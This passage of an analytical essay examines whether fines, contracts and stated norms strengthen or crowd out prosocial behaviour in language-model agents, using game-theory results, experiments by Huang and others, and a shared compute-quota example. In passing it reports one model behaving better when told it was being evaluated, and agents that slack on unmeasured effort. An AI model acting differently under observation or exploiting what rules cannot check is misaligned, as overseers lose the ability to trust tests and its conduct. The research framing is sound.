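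Hu and colleagues also ran an eleventh round without the altruists, in which each agent played once with nine strangers. The agent had no record of past contributions except its own last summary of its beliefs. Most agents returned to self-interest, which the researchers take to mean that the agents had not internalized the norm. This was the likely outcome, because a model whose weights stay fixed could carry over only what the summary contained.

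GPT-4.1 was an exception while the altruists were present. When contributions were public and the group included two altruists, it contributed more than it expected from others, which suggests that it responded to being seen. Designers can use a few unconditionally prosocial agents to sustain a group's contributions, but the effect seems to last only while those agents stay.

### What a contract cannot reach

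None of these experiments shows why a designer would need a prosocial disposition once sanctions work. One reason, from a proof by Huang and colleagues, is that a rule can respond only to what its designer can describe and check.

The model sorts all possible situations into cells. A mechanism, which may include fines, bonuses, restrictions and recommendations, can depend on the cell but not on the situation within it, so it must treat every situation in a cell alike. A cell is incontractible if no single set of actions is best in every situation it contains. For example, two firms' agents might do best to rewrite a program thoroughly in one situation and to patch it quickly in another. If the contract cannot describe the difference, both situations fall in one cell, and any fixed instruction is wrong in at least one of them.

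Let W*(ω) be the highest total payoff the agents could reach in situation ω. Let W^SI(M, ω) be the highest total that self-interested agents can reach under mechanism M in an equilibrium, meaning a set of actions from which no agent gains by deviating alone. The cooperation gap is the average difference between them:

Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W^SI(M, ω)]

The theorem is that Δ(M) is positive for every mechanism in the class if the environment has what Huang and colleagues call strict incontractibility. This property holds if, under every mechanism the designer could choose, there is a positive probability of a situation in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium.

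The proof is short. In those situations, self-interested agents must settle on an outcome worse than the best one, so the gap between the two is positive. In every other situation the gap is zero or more, since no equilibrium can beat the best outcome. The average gap is therefore positive. Huang and colleagues also show that it is at least the probability of the least likely situation multiplied by the smallest loss from missing the best outcome.

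The theorem is correct, but it assumes most of its conclusion. Its practical relevance depends on when the assumption holds, and an appendix gives two sufficient conditions. One is that an agent can defect without changing any evidence the mechanism can use. A fine would then fall equally on agents that defected and agents that did not, so it gives neither a reason to cooperate. The other is that penalties are capped below the gain from defecting. If defecting gains an agent 5 and the largest possible fine is 3, the agent will defect and pay the fine.

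The gap can also be very small. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, as in their example of the two software firms, a contract can depend on whether an agent takes part but not on its effort. The following payoffs for two participating agents fit their formulas.

| Points for this agent (total for both) | Partner works hard | Partner slacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works hard | 10 (20) | 7 (19) |
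| Agent slacks | 12 (19) | 6 (12) |

An agent whose partner works hard gains 2 points by slacking, so no contract based only on participation can make both work hard. In the best equilibrium, one works hard and the other slacks, and their total is 19, one point short of the maximum. The theorem guarantees a loss here, but a designer might not think a loss this small is worth much trouble to avoid.

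A prosocial agent in this model maximizes V = u + λW, where u is its own payoff, W is the total payoff for everyone, and λ is the weight it gives to that total. When its partner works hard, V is 10 + 20λ if the agent works hard and 12 + 19λ if it slacks, so it works hard if λ is at least 2. Equivalently, slacking raises the agent's payoff by 2 and lowers its partner's by 3, so the agent must weight its partner's payoff at least two thirds as much as its own.

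Huang and colleagues prove that a high enough λ closes the gap under fairly mild conditions, and that a positive λ never destroys an efficient equilibrium that self-interested agents could already sustain. In both results, λ is fixed. A contract can change u through fines and transfers, but not λ. The model therefore assumes separability and cannot be used to test whether contracts and dispositions weaken each other.

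The advice changes if that assumption is relaxed. If two agents have λ = 2.5 without a contract, both working hard is an equilibrium and a contract is unnecessary. If the designer adds a contract anyway and its fines lower λ to 1.5, each agent gains by slacking when the other works, and the total falls to 19 or less. A larger fine would not help, because a contract cannot offset a weaker disposition when its fines cannot depend on the relevant behavior, in this case effort.

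### Contracts and prosocial instructions together

The experiments that accompany the theorem come closest to the four-way design. Huang and colleagues had pairs of agents play 27,000 one-shot games, using GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. Each game was presented as a dilemma, such as whether two AI companies should enforce safeguards. Half were prisoner's dilemmas, in which defecting gives an agent a higher payoff whatever its partner does. The other half were stag hunts, in which an agent does best by cooperating if its partner cooperates, but defecting is safer.

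Some agents had instructions to maximize their own payoff, some had instructions to maximize the joint payoff, and some had neither instruction. A third of the games had no contract. In another third, the agents negotiated a written agreement that they knew nobody would enforce. In the rest, they negotiated an agreement, and another model turned it into a program that enforced it. The table gives averages over the five models in the version of the games with hidden effort.

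| Share of games reaching the best joint outcome | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, selfish instruction | 0.0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, no instruction | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, prosocial instruction | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Stag hunt, selfish instruction | 15.1% | 16.7% | 32.1% |
| Stag hunt, no instruction | 28.1% | 94.4% | 82.4% |
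| Stag hunt, prosocial instruction | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.7% |

When effort was hidden, selfish agents reached the best outcome 60 to 70 percentage points less often than prosocial ones, even with an enforced contract. Without hidden effort, the difference was 16 points and not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues base their description of the two remedies as "substitutes" and "complements" on these results. Their measure makes the hidden-effort gap look wide because it counts a game as a failure if one agent slacks, even when the pair earns 95 percent of the maximum. The gap in payoffs was smaller, at least in the stag hunt, where selfish agents under an enforced contract earned 87 percent of what prosocial agents earned without one. In the prisoner's dilemma, they earned 63 percent.

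Comparing selfish with prosocial agents cannot show whether the contract strengthens or weakens prosocial dispositions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the enforced contract alone adds 39 points and the prosocial instruction alone adds 99.5, so under simple addition the two together would reach 138 percent. They reach only 99.9 because the measure cannot exceed 100 percent. Even if the contract had halved the prosocial agents' concern for each other, the figures might look the same, provided the remaining concern was enough to produce the same behavior.

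The prosocial instruction was also a poor substitute for a prosocial disposition. In the fishing game described below, the agent was told to maximize the group's total catch, and that if it caught 10 fish and the others 40, its own reward would be 50. The agent did not have to give anything up for the others, since their catch counted as its own. It was loyally carrying out a different task, and there is little reason to expect a contract to change how such an agent valued the others' catch.

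The contracts were an imperfect proxy for sanctions too. The most common clause replaced an agent's choice with the cooperative action, and GPT-5.4 used almost no other kind. GPT-4o also wrote fines and transfers, but the published averages combine all the clause types.

### Agents without an instruction

The agents with neither instruction are more informative, because their behaviour could still change and no assigned goal determined it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an unenforced contract raised their rate of reaching the best outcome from 9 to 89 percent. A player that maximizes u + λW, with a fixed weight λ on the total W, should ignore this contract because it leaves all payoffs unchanged. The contract must have changed how the agents valued cooperation, or made them value keeping an agreement, which the model leaves out. A sample prompt supports this reading, since it calls the agreement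 "community guidelines" and tells the agent to honour its commitment.

This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a language model's prosocial behaviour responds to an institution. It resembles the restraint of the Colombian groups that had rejected the fine but had heard which choice was best for everyone. Except for GPT-5.4 mini, agents given a selfish instruction barely responded, so the message seems to work only where the principal's instructions allow prosocial behaviour.

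Enforcement appears to have made agents without an instruction slightly worse. Across the five models and two games, they reached the best outcome less often under an enforced contract than under an unenforced one in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was Grok in the prisoner's dilemma, which improved by 21 points. The average fell by 12 points in the stag hunt and by 1 point in the prisoner's dilemma. Enforcement helped the selfish agents in both games. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup's fines likewise had opposite effects on selfish and prosocial people.

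A plausible explanation is that agents take an enforced contract to set the limits of what they owe. An agent that has promised to enforce safeguards, with nobody checking, may take the promise to include working hard at it. If the contract is instead a program that ignores effort, the agent may notice this and treat effort as optional. That would be crowding out, and it would appear in the behavior the contract doesn't measure.

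The evidence for this pattern is suggestive at best. The margins of error for single models are wide, often 15 to 30 points. The agents negotiated a new contract in each condition, so the enforced contracts may have differed in content, and the program that carried them out may have misread some. The researchers designed the experiment to compare selfish with prosocial agents, and a reader who searches a table of averages will find some patterns by chance.

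A smaller test avoids the problem of differing contracts. Using only Grok 4.1 Fast, Huang and colleagues gave agents an identical rule and changed only whether the prompt said that it would be enforced. Stated enforcement cut violations from 27 to 4 percent of choices in the one-shot games, where effort was not hidden, and from 85 to 51 percent in the fishing game, with selfish agents and a cap of 3 tons a month. So Grok at least responds to stated enforcement, which earlier evidence on incentives had left in doubt. Both results concern the act that the rule names. Effort that the rule does not name could still have fallen, and this test did not measure it.

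### The fishing game

In Huang and colleagues' other setting, five agents fished a lake for up to 12 months. The lake held 100 tons of fish, and whatever remained after each month's fishing doubled, up to that limit. The group could sustainably catch at most 50 tons a month, or 600 over the whole game. If the stock fell below 5 tons, the lake collapsed. In some games the growth rate varied at random, so a contract could not specify the right cap in advance. The researchers ran 900 games, with the number of prosocial agents ranging from zero to five.

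Averaged over all contract conditions, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and made the lake's fish stock last four months longer. Unenforced contracts added about 30 tons. Enforced contracts reduced the catch by 28 tons when the stock's growth was predictable and made no significant difference when it was not.

The enforced rule made things worse here because of the contracts, not because of crowding out. Agents set caps far below what the lake could sustain, and when an enforced contract was demonstrably wasteful, they renegotiated it in only 12 percent of the rounds in which they could have. One contract written by GPT-4o limited each agent to 1.5 tons a month until the stock recovered to 75, and made anyone who exceeded the limit forfeit two months' catch. Such a rule reduces an agent's catch however much the agent cares about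 the others.

The game's one measure that comes close to motive is the catch each agent requested, which the enforcing program recorded even when it cut the catch down to the cap. Selfish agents still tried to take too much in 28 percent of rounds under enforced contracts, compared with 39 percent under unenforced ones. Comparing this rate for agents with a moderate concern for others, with and without a contract, would show whether enforcement had weakened that concern.

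### What each experiment can identify

| Experiment | Baseline without sanctions? | Benchmark for separability? | Phase after removal? | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teo | Yes | No. Nobody calculated how a selfish player would respond to the punishment that agents gave out | No | Whether a punishment stage raises contributions |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | No. Agents chose their group each round | No | No | Which models seek out sanctions, and how they use them |
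| Hu and colleagues | Yes, but no condition had a sanction | No | Yes, one round after the altruists left | Whether altruistic partners raise others' contributions |
| Huang and colleagues, one-shot games | Yes | Partly. They varied both remedies, but prosocial agents were already at the ceiling | No | Whether each remedy improves outcomes without the other |
| Huang and colleagues, stated enforcement | No. Every agent had the rule | No | No | Whether a belief in enforcement reduces violations of the rule |
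| Huang and colleagues, fishing game | Yes | Partly. Badly drafted caps also lowered catches | No | How much prosocial agents add under each kind of contract |

No experiment in the table has all three features, and the only one with a removal phase had no sanction. The results so far are compatible with crowding out, with crowding in through the message of an agreed rule, and with separability in the models that responded only to their own payoffs from the start.

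Huang and colleagues estimated λ by fitting a model of noisy choice to each language model's play in the simple games without contracts. The estimate for GPT-4o was 4.1 or more, which means it counted a partner's points at 80 percent of its own or above. The estimates for the other four were at or near zero. The researchers did not repeat the estimate under a contract. Doing so, with the fines entered into the payoffs, would test more directly whether the contract changes λ. The estimates may not carry over well between games, since Gemma's was zero and it still reached the best outcome in 77 percent of the stag hunts with hidden effort and no contract.

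The agents in such a test would need a moderate prosocial disposition. In the hidden-effort game, an agent works hard if it counts its partner's points at two thirds or more of its own. Agents trained or instructed to count them at 60, 70 and 80 percent would fall on both sides of that threshold, so a small change in the weight could change their behaviour. If those at 70 percent worked hard under an unenforced rule but slacked once the same rule carried a fine, the fine would have weakened the disposition. Removing the fine partway through the conversation and comparing these agents with others that never faced it would show whether they went back to working hard.

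## Setting penalties when motives respond to them

Economists have worked out when a fine that weakens people's prosocial motives should be smaller, and often it shouldn't be. *Social preferences and public economics* (Bowles and Hwang, 2008) compares two planners who subsidize contributions to a public good. The naive planner assumes separability, while the sophisticated planner knows that the subsidy changes people's motives, and by how much. A platform that follows *Institutional AI* and sets sanctions without regard to what happens inside a model is in the naive planner's position.

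### Reaching a target

In the earlier subsidy example, a prosocial member contributes 30 units without a subsidy, 10 out of self-interest and 20 out of social preferences. Suppose that both planners want 40. The naive planner expects each unit of subsidy to add one unit, offers 10, and gets only 32. The sophisticated planner allows for the crowding effects of the example (λc = −0.3 and λm = −0.01) and solves

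10 + s + 20(1 − 0.3 − 0.01s) = 40

The left side simplifies to 24 + 0.8s, so the answer is 20, twice the naive planner's figure. When the target is fixed, a less effective penalty has to be larger.

Bowles and Hwang give a general formula for the case without a categorical effect:

s = D/(1 + λ)

Here D is the extra push that people need to reach the target, and λ is the amount of motive that each unit of subsidy adds or removes. (In the notation used so far, λ is λ0 times λm, or −0.2 in the example.) If D is 10, the right subsidy is 12.5 when λ is −0.2, 20 when it is −0.5, and 100 when it is −0.9. At −1 or below, a subsidy no longer raises contributions, so the sophisticated planner offers none. With crowding in, λ is positive and a smaller subsidy is enough, such as 8 when λ is 0.25.

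### Larger, smaller or none

A planner with a fixed target does not consider what reaching it is worth. The planner in Hwang and Bowles (2014), *Optimal Incentives with State-Dependent Preferences*, instead maximizes the project's benefits minus the costs of contributing and of running the subsidy. A larger subsidy costs more to run because it gives people more reason to misreport what they gave.

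The earlier numbers can illustrate their result. Suppose the group has five members. Each unit contributed is worth 10 to each of them, or 50 in total, so contributions are worth raising until they reach 50 per member. Let the running cost per member be cs²/2, where c is 0.25 if monitoring is cheap and 2 if it is expensive. The planner raises the subsidy until the last unit of it does as much good as it costs:

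(50 − a) × (contribution added per unit of subsidy) = cs

| Effect of the subsidy on motives | Best subsidy, cheap monitoring | Best subsidy, expensive monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| None (the naive planner's assumption) | 16 | 6.7 |
| Marginal crowding out only (λm = −0.01) | 18 | 6.1 |
| Marginal and categorical crowding out (λc = −0.3 as well) | 23.4 | None |

Marginal crowding out affects the planner's choice of subsidy in two opposite ways. It leaves contributions further below 50, where another unit of contribution does more good, which favours a larger subsidy. It also cuts the effect of each unit of subsidy by a fifth, which favours a smaller one. When monitoring is cheap, the naive planner sets a subsidy of 16 and expects contributions to fall 4 units short of 50, but they fall 7.2 short. Another unit of contribution is therefore worth 80 percent more than expected. This more than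 offsets the subsidy's weaker effect, so the best subsidy is larger than 16. When monitoring is expensive, the naive planner already expects a shortfall of 13.3. Crowding out raises it by only a tenth, which is too little to offset the weaker effect, so the best subsidy is smaller than the naive one.

Categorical crowding out takes away 6 units however large the subsidy is, so it does not change what the next unit of subsidy adds. It only increases the shortfall, which favours a larger subsidy. Hwang and Bowles prove that categorical crowding out justifies larger incentives in a wider range of cases than marginal crowding out.

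But the planner loses those 6 units by having any subsidy at all. When monitoring is expensive, the best positive subsidy is 7.9. It raises contributions only from 30 to 30.3, which doesn't cover the cost of running it, so the planner does better without one. As categorical crowding out gets worse, the best subsidy therefore grows for a while and then drops suddenly to zero. In one of Hwang and Bowles's own numerical examples, the planner drops the subsidy when its mere presence destroys about 57 percent of the motive.

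Crowding out can make a larger subsidy the best choice even though the subsidy achieves little. In a simulation by Bowles and Hwang, in which the first contributions to a project matter much more than later ones, severe marginal crowding out (λ = −0.9) raised the best subsidy from 0.671 to 0.769, but contributions fell from 0.215 to 0.024.

In the 2008 model, the planner also counts the satisfaction that people get from giving, so a subsidy that reduces it does direct harm. Bowles and Hwang (2007) concluded in a draft that this planner would always subsidize less under crowding out, but they corrected this in the published article with the simulation above. The 2014 model leaves the satisfaction out. Hwang and Bowles argue that not every motive that explains behaviour has to count in judging a policy. For example, they would not count an addict's lost exhilaration against drug treatment,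 though they allow that a strict utilitarian might. The 2014 model suits AI agents better, since a prosocial disposition need not involve any enjoyment.

The same analysis applies to fines, though Hwang and Bowles expect fines to do more damage than subsidies when the damage comes from unfavorable information that people infer from the incentive. Hwang and Bowles (2017) also found that, under some conditions, incentives should be used more when they change the preferences people learn.

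All these results assume that the incentive is the planner's only tool. If the planner can also remind people of their duty, crowding out is a reason to spend more on reminders and less on the incentive. Bowles and Hwang trace a related idea to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that outlawing an act can work better than pricing it, even if both cost the offender the same, because the law also declares the act wrong. For AI agents, a platform can add a sentence stating the norm at almost no cost, so the case for answering crowding out with a larger fine is weaker than it is for people. The platform also lacks the information that the sophisticated planner uses, since nobody has estimated λc or λm for any language model.

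### A mixed population

A platform's rules apply to agents with different dispositions. With the same parameters, a subsidy of 2 adds 2 units to what a selfish agent contributes and takes 4.4 from what an agent with λ0 = 20 contributes. If a share p of the agents are prosocial, the average changes by

2(1 − p) − 4.4p = 2 − 6.4p

The average therefore rises only if fewer than about 31 percent of the agents are prosocial. This limit depends on the size of the incentive, because the categorical loss is 6 units whether the incentive is small or large.

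| Subsidy or fine per unit | The average rises if the prosocial share is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 7.5 or more | Any share |

Small penalties are therefore safest when agents are mostly selfish and most harmful when developers have succeeded in making them prosocial.

Suppose instead that a better-designed incentive of the same size slightly strengthens the motive, with λc = +0.1 and λm = 0. The selfish agent still contributes 2 more, and the prosocial agent contributes 34, which is 4 more than with no incentive. Both types contribute more, so the average rises whatever the mix. If half the agents are prosocial, it rises by 3, whereas the original incentive lowered it by 1.2. To get the same rise without changing the crowding effects, the planner would have to raise the incentive from 2 to about 6.7. Here a designer gains more by changing what the penalty conveys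 than by tripling it.

Bowles and Hwang note that a planner who knew how each citizen's motives respond could give each one a different subsidy. Governments lack this information, and unequal treatment might be unfair or politically impossible. A platform has slightly better prospects because it could test a model before admitting agents that run on it. But the test could be misleading, since Claude Sonnet 5 drove over fewer animals in the farming game when told it was being evaluated, and a firm could change its agent's instructions after admission.

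### When kinder agents punish less

So far the planner has set the penalty, but members of a group often decide for themselves whom to punish. *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) uses a model of a public goods game to show that prosocial dispositions can then weaken the penalty.

Each member contributes an effort e between 0 and 1. The others value that member's payoff at

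altruism + reciprocity × (2e − 1)

Altruism is concern for others whatever they do. Reciprocity is concern that depends on their conduct: it adds value when someone contributes more than half and subtracts it when they contribute less. Members punish only when the total is negative, so nobody punishes a member who contributes at least

e0 = (reciprocity − altruism)/(2 × reciprocity)

Suppose reciprocity is 0.5, each unit of effort returns 0.3 units to the person who makes it, and effort e has a cost of e²/2. A selfish person who faced no punishment would contribute 0.3.

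| Altruism | Effort that avoids punishment | Effort people choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |

At low levels of altruism, people contribute just enough to avoid punishment, and that amount falls as altruism rises. At 0.2, the group contributes no more than selfish people would without punishment. Above 0.2, altruism itself raises contributions, but it has to reach two thirds before the group does as well as it did with no altruism.

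Some evidence supports the assumption that kind people punish less. Hwang and Bowles cite an experiment in which American students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishing low contributors. Russian adults who contributed more to the public good also punished low contributors less. Both correlations are modest, and neither shows that a kinder group ends up contributing less.

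The effect disappears if a program applies the fine, because the program's threshold doesn't fall when the agents become kinder. Apart from any crowding, altruism can then only raise contributions. But few platforms automate everything. Agents may help to draft the rules, report violations, or vote on whether to suspend another agent, and an altruistic agent could be lenient at each step. In the game where agents chose their own institution, GPT-4o nearly always joined the group that could punish and then punished almost nobody. That fits the model, although GPT-4o's groups may have had few free riders to punish. A better test would place one program that never contributes among agents instructed to give others low, medium or high weight. If the kinder agents punish the program less and contributions fall over time, while contributions stay steady in groups with an automatic fine, then AI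 agents have the same problem as people.

### Conditions for reinforcing an agent's disposition

In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues distinguish sanctions from the institutional functions that make them interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. They want researchers to evaluate models inside institutions, because individually aligned agents can still do badly together, and they argue that agent societies don't simply need more punishment. These institutional functions could determine whether λc is negative or positive. The human evidence suggests six more specific conditions under which a penalty might strengthen an agent's disposition. All six are hypotheses about AI agents, and some have no direct evidence yet.

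A penalty is easier to interpret if whoever sets it states the norm and the reason for it. Colombian villagers took less from a common pool, at least for a while, after simply being told what was best for the group. In language models, the best evidence is that agents without a selfish or prosocial instruction reached the best joint outcome far more often after negotiating a contract, even though nobody would enforce it. This shows the effect of a stated norm, but not whether a fine adds to or subtracts from that effect. *Institutional AI*, a companion study to the framework of the same name described earlier, comes close to the design needed to test this. It places language-model firms in a simulated market and compares no governance, a written ban on collusion, and rules that a system enforces as the market runs. A fourth condition, with enforcement but no stated ban, would let researchers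 compare the joint effect of norm and sanction with the sum of their separate effects.

A related condition is that the penalty should not look like a price. Kornhauser and colleagues found that a fine paid to the injured partner made prosocial people less reliable, while one paid to the experimenter made them more reliable. Among models, renaming the sanction a "fee" had no consistent effect in Teo's public goods game, but several open models kept more money for themselves when sharing was presented as a currency exchange. An experiment could test whether the framing matters by imposing the same charge on every agent and describing it to some as the price of an extra unit and to others as a penalty for breaking a limit. Half of each group would also read the instruction suggested earlier, in which the principal forbids breaking the limit even if the charge is worth paying.

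Penalties should also fall on defectors and reassure cooperators. Japanese students contributed more after hearing that others, but not they, would be punished for free riding. Peer sanctions among language models may not meet this condition, because agents at three of Teo's six model sizes punished high contributors more than low ones. Mistakes by an automatic system could do similar damage. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents maintain, therefore treats a malfunctioning agent differently from a hostile one. An experimenter could copy the Japanese design, then have the system fine a random 5 or 20 percent of cooperators to see how much error it takes to undo the reassurance.

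Findings about legitimacy are harder to apply to AI agents. People complied more with penalties they had voted for and with monitors they had elected, and they discounted punishment by enforcers who profited from it. Nobody has isolated either effect in language models, because in the one experiment where agents chose an institution, the cooperative models chose differently from the rest. An experiment can avoid this selection problem as Dal Bó and colleagues did with people, by letting the agents vote and having a computer decide at random whether to follow the vote. But a loyal agent may care more about whether its principal accepted the rule than about its own vote, so the experiment should vary that too. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) treats people as the only source of legitimacy and calls for human authority over the goals that agents pursue together and the risks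 they may take.

A penalty should be either negligible and paired with a clear message, or large enough to deter by itself. In the mixed population above, the harm came from a penalty between those extremes, big enough to change how agents see the situation but too small to offset that change. Similarly, in a contract game with American students, listed in Bowles and Hwang's draft, moderately strong enforcement crowded out honesty, and compliance did not rise steadily with enforcement. The Swiss fine for not voting shows that a tiny penalty can work when its meaning is clear. Experiments with language models have so far compared a sanction with none, or stated enforcement with no enforcement, so they cannot show whether compliance dips at moderate penalties. Testing for a dip requires a series of fines, starting with a stated norm and no fine and ending well above the gain from defecting.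 Avoiding moderate penalties can conflict with proportionality, since a fine that matches a small offence is often moderate.

Finally, the penalty should be reversible, so that an agent can regain its standing and the rule can end without lasting damage. Parents in Haifa kept arriving late after the fine ended, and German students in another experiment in the same draft worked less under piece rates and continued to do so after the rates ended. For a model with fixed weights, researchers could check whether behaviour recovers by running the removal test described earlier twice, once with the record of violations deleted and once with it left in place.

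### A shared computing quota

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count computing power among the "artificial commons" that AI agents already share. Suppose agents from five firms share one computing cluster, and each firm has a quota of 100 units an hour. An extra unit is usually worth 5 cents to the firm that uses it and costs the other firms 8 cents in delays. The platform could charge for every unit over the quota, or state a limit and suspend agents that break it.

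A charge of 8 cents a unit would make a firm pay the full cost of the delays it causes. A selfish agent would then exceed its quota only when an extra unit was worth more than 8 cents to its firm, in which case using it benefits the group. Agents can therefore treat this charge as a price without doing harm. Losing their concern for others might even help, because an agent that counted others' losses at 0.7 of their value would add 5.6 cents to the 8-cent charge and refuse a unit worth 10 cents to its firm, even though using it would benefit the group.

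A charge of 3 cents is riskier because the platform would be relying on agents' concern for others, which the charge itself might weaken. The selfish agent pays the charge and still gains 2 cents on each extra unit. An agent that cares about the others holds back only if it still counts their losses at a quarter of their value or more, and the charge might push it below that level.

Even the full charge covers only what the platform can meter. An agent could still reserve units it doesn't need, or run heavy jobs at the busiest hour when they could wait until night. The cooperation gap that Huang and colleagues describe appears in these unmetered choices, where a prosocial disposition matters most. If agents take the charge to mean that anything they pay for is acceptable, they may also feel free to do anything they aren't charged for.

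A stated limit conveys a different message, such as "Please stay within 100 units an hour, because beyond that other firms' work slows down." Suspension brings the platform no revenue, so neither the agents nor their firms have reason to suspect that the platform wants violations. It also keeps an agent that ignores the message off the cluster. *Deliberative Curation* stresses this containment for agents that keep no memory between sessions, because a past penalty cannot deter them.

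But suspension alone is a poor deterrent. Say the platform notices half of all violations and suspends the agent for an hour, which costs its firm 100 units worth 5 cents each, or 5 dollars. The expected loss is 2.50 dollars, which is what the firm gains from 50 extra units. The penalty gives an agent that wants 20 extra units a reason to hold back, but not one that wants 80. Because the suspension is the same length for any violation, it also gives an agent that breaks the limit no reason to keep the violation small.

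The remedy is to make large violations impossible. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) distinguishes two ways to implement *norms* in computing systems: regimentation, which makes it impossible to break a rule, and enforcement, which detects violations and sanctions them. If the cluster refuses requests above 150 units, no violation it allows is worth an even chance of suspension. A hard cap at 100 would prevent all violations, but it would leave capacity idle whenever the other firms had no work to run.

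| Condition | Charge per extra unit | Stated limit backed by suspension |
|---|---|---|
| States the norm and its reason | Only if the platform adds a notice | Yes, if the notice says why |
| Does not look like a price | Fails, which matters only if the charge is below the harm | Likely to hold |
| Falls on defectors and reassures cooperators | Rises with overuse, but firms can pay to continue | Stops overuse, but may catch malfunctioning agents |
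| Legitimate source | Doubtful if the platform keeps the money | Stronger if the firms agreed to the limit |
| Negligible or large | 8 cents is large enough, 3 cents is not | Large enough with the cap at 150 |
| Reversible | The firm does not get its money back | The platform lifts it once the fault is fixed |

If the platform can measure nearly all the harm, the full charge is simpler than a limit and lets firms with urgent work go ahead. If much of the harm is hard to measure, a limit with a stated reason and a cap is probably better, because it gives the agents less reason to stop thinking about the other firms. The platform can soften suspension by using the sequence in *Deliberative Curation*, which starts with a warning, then moves to slower access, suspension and finally a ban. Under that sequence, the operator hears of the more serious steps and can repair the agent.

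That preference for a limit is inferred from experiments on people and separate findings about models. A platform could test it in a simulated cluster by giving agents the 3-cent charge, the 8-cent charge, the limit with suspension, or the notice alone, then recording how many units they use over quota and how many they reserve but leave idle. If idle reservations rise under the charges but not under the limit, the charges are displacing concern in behaviour they don't apply to.

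### Local detail

Rachel Kranton objects that advice of this kind depends on details no general theory supplies. In *The Moral Economy*, Bowles rewrote the Haifa notice to show how a fine could appeal to parents' better motives. In his version, a "Council of Parents" thanks parents for being punctual, offers an award of 500 shekels for a perfect record, and sets a fine of 1,000 shekels for lateness, announced at the annual party for parents and staff. The money goes to a Teacher of the Year celebration, and a committee hears excuses.

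Kranton asks whether such parties are customary in Haifa, whether parents there would accept public shaming, and whether the centres even have a council of parents. An appeal that moves people in one place might seem absurd or insulting in another. She adds that a notice with no moral appeal isn't neutral, because leaving the appeal out also affects how parents interpret the fine. Nobody has tested Bowles's version.

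The objection has some force for AI agents. For them, local detail includes the model, its version, and every other line in its instructions. In the farming game, deleting four ordinary points about how the tractor worked cut the rate at which one model killed animals from 39 to about 4 percent. A notice that strengthens one model's disposition might do nothing for another, and a platform that serves five firms may be giving the same rule to five different models.

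Kranton proposes keeping the general principles and testing them in each setting. She borrows Esther Duflo's comparison of economists to plumbers, who install a policy, watch where it leaks and adjust it. In Duflo's main example, fewer than 10 percent of poor families in Tangier took up interest-free loans for a water connection, but 69 percent did once researchers helped with the paperwork. The principle that cheap credit helps was sound, but the application procedure had kept families from getting the loans.

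The case for testing a penalty before adopting it is stronger for AI agents than for parents. A platform can run the same agents through ten versions of a notice in an afternoon, with and without the fine, and avoid the late pickups that a trial at a day-care centre could cause. It can test a new model before admitting it and repeat the test when a firm changes its agent's instructions. The general conditions then help the platform choose which versions to try. Testing cannot show how agents behave when they have no sign that they are in a test, so the platform also has to monitor reservations, delays and reported violations after the rule takes effect.
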